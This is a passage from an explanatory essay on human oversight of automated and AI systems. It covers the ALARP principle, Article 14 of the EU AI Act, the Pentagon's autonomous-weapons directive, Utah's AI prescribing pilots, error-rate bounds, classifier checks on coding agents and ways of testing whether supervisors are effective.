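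The order is only a default. Removing a hazard can also remove the benefit. For example, preventing a pump from delivering morphine would also prevent it from relieving pain. Automatic protection can also fail, as the cut-off switch at Buncefield did because it lacked a padlock.

A person can intervene successfully only if they have a warning that does not depend on the failed part, enough time to reach a safe state, the authority to act and recent practice. If the organisation cannot provide all four, the assessor should not count the person as reducing the risk and should return to the options higher on the list.

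### How much safety is enough

In Britain, the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle determines when a company can stop adding safeguards. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained that an employer can refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer must therefore still take a precaution whose burden slightly outweighs its benefit, and has to prove the gross disproportion to refuse one.

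HSE applies this test between two limits. It normally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. Below about one in a million, it regards the risk as broadly acceptable.

Suppose the fuel depot, whose alarm has its own sensor, is considering a second automatic cut-off. It would cost £2 million, last 20 years and prevent nine in ten of the remaining overflows. Each overflow would cause £20 million of harm, including a money value for deaths and injuries. Whether the cut-off is worth buying depends on how often the operator fails to respond to the alarm.

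| Operator's failure rate | Overflows prevented per year | Harm prevented over 20 years | Cost ÷ harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00056 | £0.22 million | 9 |
| 59% | 0.0033 | £1.3 million | 1.5 |

HSE sets no fixed multiple at which a safeguard's cost becomes grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A company could argue that nine times the benefit is too much, but could hardly argue that for one and a half times. An assessor who gives the operator too much credit can therefore use the ALARP test to reject a safeguard that the law requires.

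The test also requires a reasonable estimate of how often failures occur. The depot has decades of industry data, but a company with a new AI agent may have none, in which case a detailed comparison of costs would be little more than a guess. Such a company can more easily justify limiting what the agent can affect, because those limits cap the loss whatever the failure rate.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

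European law separately requires human oversight, and this duty will apply to listed high-risk uses from December 2027. *Article 14*, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's AI Act website, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must address risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, particularly those that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements. This resembles the engineers' order, in which the person deals with the risks that remain after the other safeguards.

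The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The maker can build them into the system, specify them for the customer to carry out, or do both. The article has no scale for deciding what is commensurate. A recruiter with several days to reorder a list of job applicants may need only a clear explanation of the ranking. Someone overseeing software that dispatches ambulances would need to be able to override it within seconds.

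As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The last item requires more than a stop button, since a button that stops a car in the fast lane would not satisfy it. The item on automation bias is weaker, because people can know about the bias and still accept bad advice. The article does not require anyone to measure how often people do this or how often they catch errors, and it sets no minimum for the time they have to respond. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline that goes through the article paragraph by paragraph.

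Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a suspect's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Suppose the software produces 100 false matches a year and each checker accepts one false match in ten. One checker would let 10 through. Two independent checkers would let 1 through, but two with what THERP calls high dependence between them would let through 5 or 6. A second checker who sees the first one's verdict therefore adds much less protection than one who works separately.

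The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The US military relies more on approval before use. Its main policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before it is fielded. At the second review, they must verify that the controls, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. Requiring a demonstration is a higher standard than Article 14's requirement to enable overseers, although the directive sets no pass mark for it.

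McFarland separates direct control of a weapon, such as aiming and pulling a trigger, from the wider control that armed forces exercise through reviews, training and the vetting of targets. The senior review is part of this wider control. It can keep a badly designed weapon out of service, but it cannot stop an attack that has started. To limit attacks under way, the directive requires weapons to stay within the time and area their commanders intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or ask an operator before continuing.

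Weapons exempt from senior review include those that attack only targets an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects rather than people are also exempt. For crewed bases and ships, this second exemption covers "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which many missiles may arrive within seconds. Having a supervisor helps exempt the weapon from review, even though these attacks leave the supervisor the least time to intervene. The exemption is easier to justify by the weapon's purpose than by its supervision, since shooting at an incoming missile is less likely to kill a bystander and doing nothing may kill the crew.

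The directive lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This is looser than ALARP, which requires a company to keep reducing a tolerable risk until the next step would cost far too much. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review.

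An update to the directive is overdue. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough to analyze the risks to American troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

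CSIS wants the update to treat software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. A weapon currently counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chooses the target, even when software recommended it. If operators accept nearly every recommendation, the weapon is more autonomous in practice than the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is meant to cover.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

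Utah has tried a third approach, in which oversight loosens as experience builds up. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot with the company Nolla Health, whose AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

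| Patients | What a doctor does | What the review can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves each prescription | All the harm from a wrong prescription |
| 101–500 | Reviews each decision afterwards | Further harm, if the patient can be reached and stops the treatment |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Mostly harm to later patients |

The short list removes much of the risk. Acne is rarely an emergency, and a patient can usually stop using an unsuitable cream. Such software would probably fall into category II of the IMDRF matrix, because it chooses a treatment for a non-serious condition.

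The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets up a 12-month pilot and requires the company to follow its safety protocol. Every party must agree in writing to any change to the protocol. The company cannot use its terms of service to exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. This liability gives the company a financial reason to want reviewers who find mistakes, and makes it harder to leave the blame with the doctor.

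Utah already had a pilot for renewing prescriptions, run by the company Doctronic. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression, and doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The larger number of reviews suits the higher risk, since a mistake with a diabetes drug can put someone in hospital.

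### What 100 clean cases can show

Suppose the doctors find no errors among Nolla's first 100 patients. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the AI makes an error with probability *p*, independently for each patient, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Cases without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
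|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |

Dividing three by the number of cases approximates the bound. One error among the 100 cases would raise it to about 4.7%, and one among the 500 to about 0.9%.

An error rate of 3% may be tolerable if the usual result is irritated skin, but it would be unacceptable for insulin. Even 500 cases without a dangerous reaction could not rule out one that affects one patient in 1,000, because there would be a 61% chance of not seeing it in that many cases. The company would also learn little about kinds of patient who were rare among the 500.

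The bounds assume that doctors notice every error. If they notice only half, the bounds double, to about 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. Doctors also disagree about what an error is. In the first five months of the renewal pilot, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first doctor did not approve, a second reviewed the case. Overall, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI's apparent error rate was therefore 9% if one objection counts as an error, or 3% if both doctors must object.

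Sampling finds large problems much faster than small ones. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and a doctor checks 20 of them, catching every error in those 20. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, the doctor has a 64% chance of finding an error in the first week. If it raises the rate to 1%, the chance is only 18%, and it takes 15 weeks to reach 95%. By then the AI will have issued about 150 wrong prescriptions. A company could reduce this delay by checking more prescriptions for a few weeks after each update.

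### Frequent decisions and irreversible ones

A doctor can read 100 prescriptions, but nobody can carefully approve every command from an agent that acts every five seconds. In Anthropic's permission-prompt study, an automatic classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did. These are good reasons to move people from frequent decisions to the few where they have time and a mistake would be permanent.

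| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent or fast | Automatic check, with a person sampling afterwards | Strict limits and automatic protection; a delay if the task allows one |
| Rare and slow | Automatic check, with a person reviewing the result | Approval by a person who has evidence and time |

Some companies already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, describes three that use the classifier in Claude Code. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and the classifier judges the rest. One Nuro engineer uses the classifier for all his coding but reviews comments on colleagues' code himself before they go out. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, goes back to checking each action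 by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health does not let the classifier approve messages to other people.

The seller chose to interview these satisfied customers, so their experience is weak evidence of safety. For example, Gusto found that the classifier had blocked something in roughly 10% of its sessions, but that figure does not measure how many dangerous actions it allowed. The arrangement is still sensible, because each person is guarding something they understand and would be sorry to get wrong.

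An automatic check needs the same scrutiny as a human one, because it may share the agent's blind spots. Decisions that are both frequent and irreversible are the hardest to safeguard, and sometimes it is better not to let the system make them.

### Testing the human safeguard in service

An organisation that relies on a person as a safeguard has to keep checking that the person is still effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but only an experiment or a record of real incidents can show how often people press it in time.

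| Test | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drills | Whether the whole override works, including the safe state | Staff know the date, or the drill ends when someone answers the alarm |
| Planted errors | The share of errors a supervisor catches | The errors are easier to spot than real ones |
| Response times | Whether people act within the time available | The average hides the slowest cases |
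| Override rates | How often people reject the system's decisions | A low rate can mean a good system or an inattentive supervisor |

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes the agent made. Suppose a supervisor reviews 5,000 of an agent's decisions and correctly rejects 10. The supervisor caught every mistake if the agent made only 10, but just one in ten if it made 100. The override rate is 0.2% in both cases, so the organisation needs an independent audit or planted errors to estimate what share of mistakes the supervisor catches.

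The organisation should also decide in advance what result would prompt a reassessment. Suppose the risk assessment assumes that supervisors miss one error in ten, and the organisation plants 20 errors every three months. It would expect two misses each time. If the assumption were right, five or more misses would occur only about 4% of the time, so five is a reasonable trigger. A team that missed half the errors would reach five misses 99% of the time, but one that missed a quarter would do so only 59% of the time, so the organisation should also add up results over several three-month periods.

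Some changes should also prompt a review, even if nothing has gone wrong. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. It also requires monitoring for changes in the weapon's data and use. A civilian organisation could adopt much of that list and add changes on the human side, such as more machines for each supervisor, longer shifts, new staff or a different screen.

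When a trigger goes off because the system has got worse, it makes sense to return to an earlier stage of oversight, with a person approving every action. But if the problem is that the supervisors are performing worse, extra approvals would only give tired people more to read. The organisation should instead reduce what the system can do until it has fixed the problem, for example by lowering the refund agent's nightly limit.

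### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they expect oversight that people, the evidence suggests, cannot provide. The policies still make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a promise of human review seems to answer the objections. They can also turn the official overseeing the algorithm into a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures the official had little power to prevent.

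Green proposes replacing this with what he calls institutional oversight. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with their approval.

Supporters of mandatory oversight can reply that Article 14 does not excuse a faulty system. The AI Act has separate requirements, including for accuracy and data quality, and appointing a person who cannot oversee a system effectively does not satisfy the article's wording. Supporters also value human oversight for more than catching errors. Someone refused a benefit may want an official who can listen to an unusual story and has the power to change the decision. If lawmakers dropped the oversight requirement before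 better institutions existed, some organisations would remove that official.

The reply is persuasive about appeals, where the affected person points out the possible error and the official has time to consider it, but less so about continuous monitoring, where the official has to find the error alone. The Act's wording will protect people in such monitoring only if regulators test whether oversight works rather than accept a job description as proof. Lawmakers could provide that test by adding Green's demand for evidence to a duty of oversight, without abolishing the duty.

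His demand for public approval is harder to extend beyond government, since a shop cannot hold a public review of every refund agent. Utah's agreement with Nolla partly meets that demand. A state office negotiated the terms, and the company can give anonymized data to auditors vetted by that office so they can check its results. But officials, rather than the public, approved the pilot, and the agreement states that this is not an endorsement of the technology.
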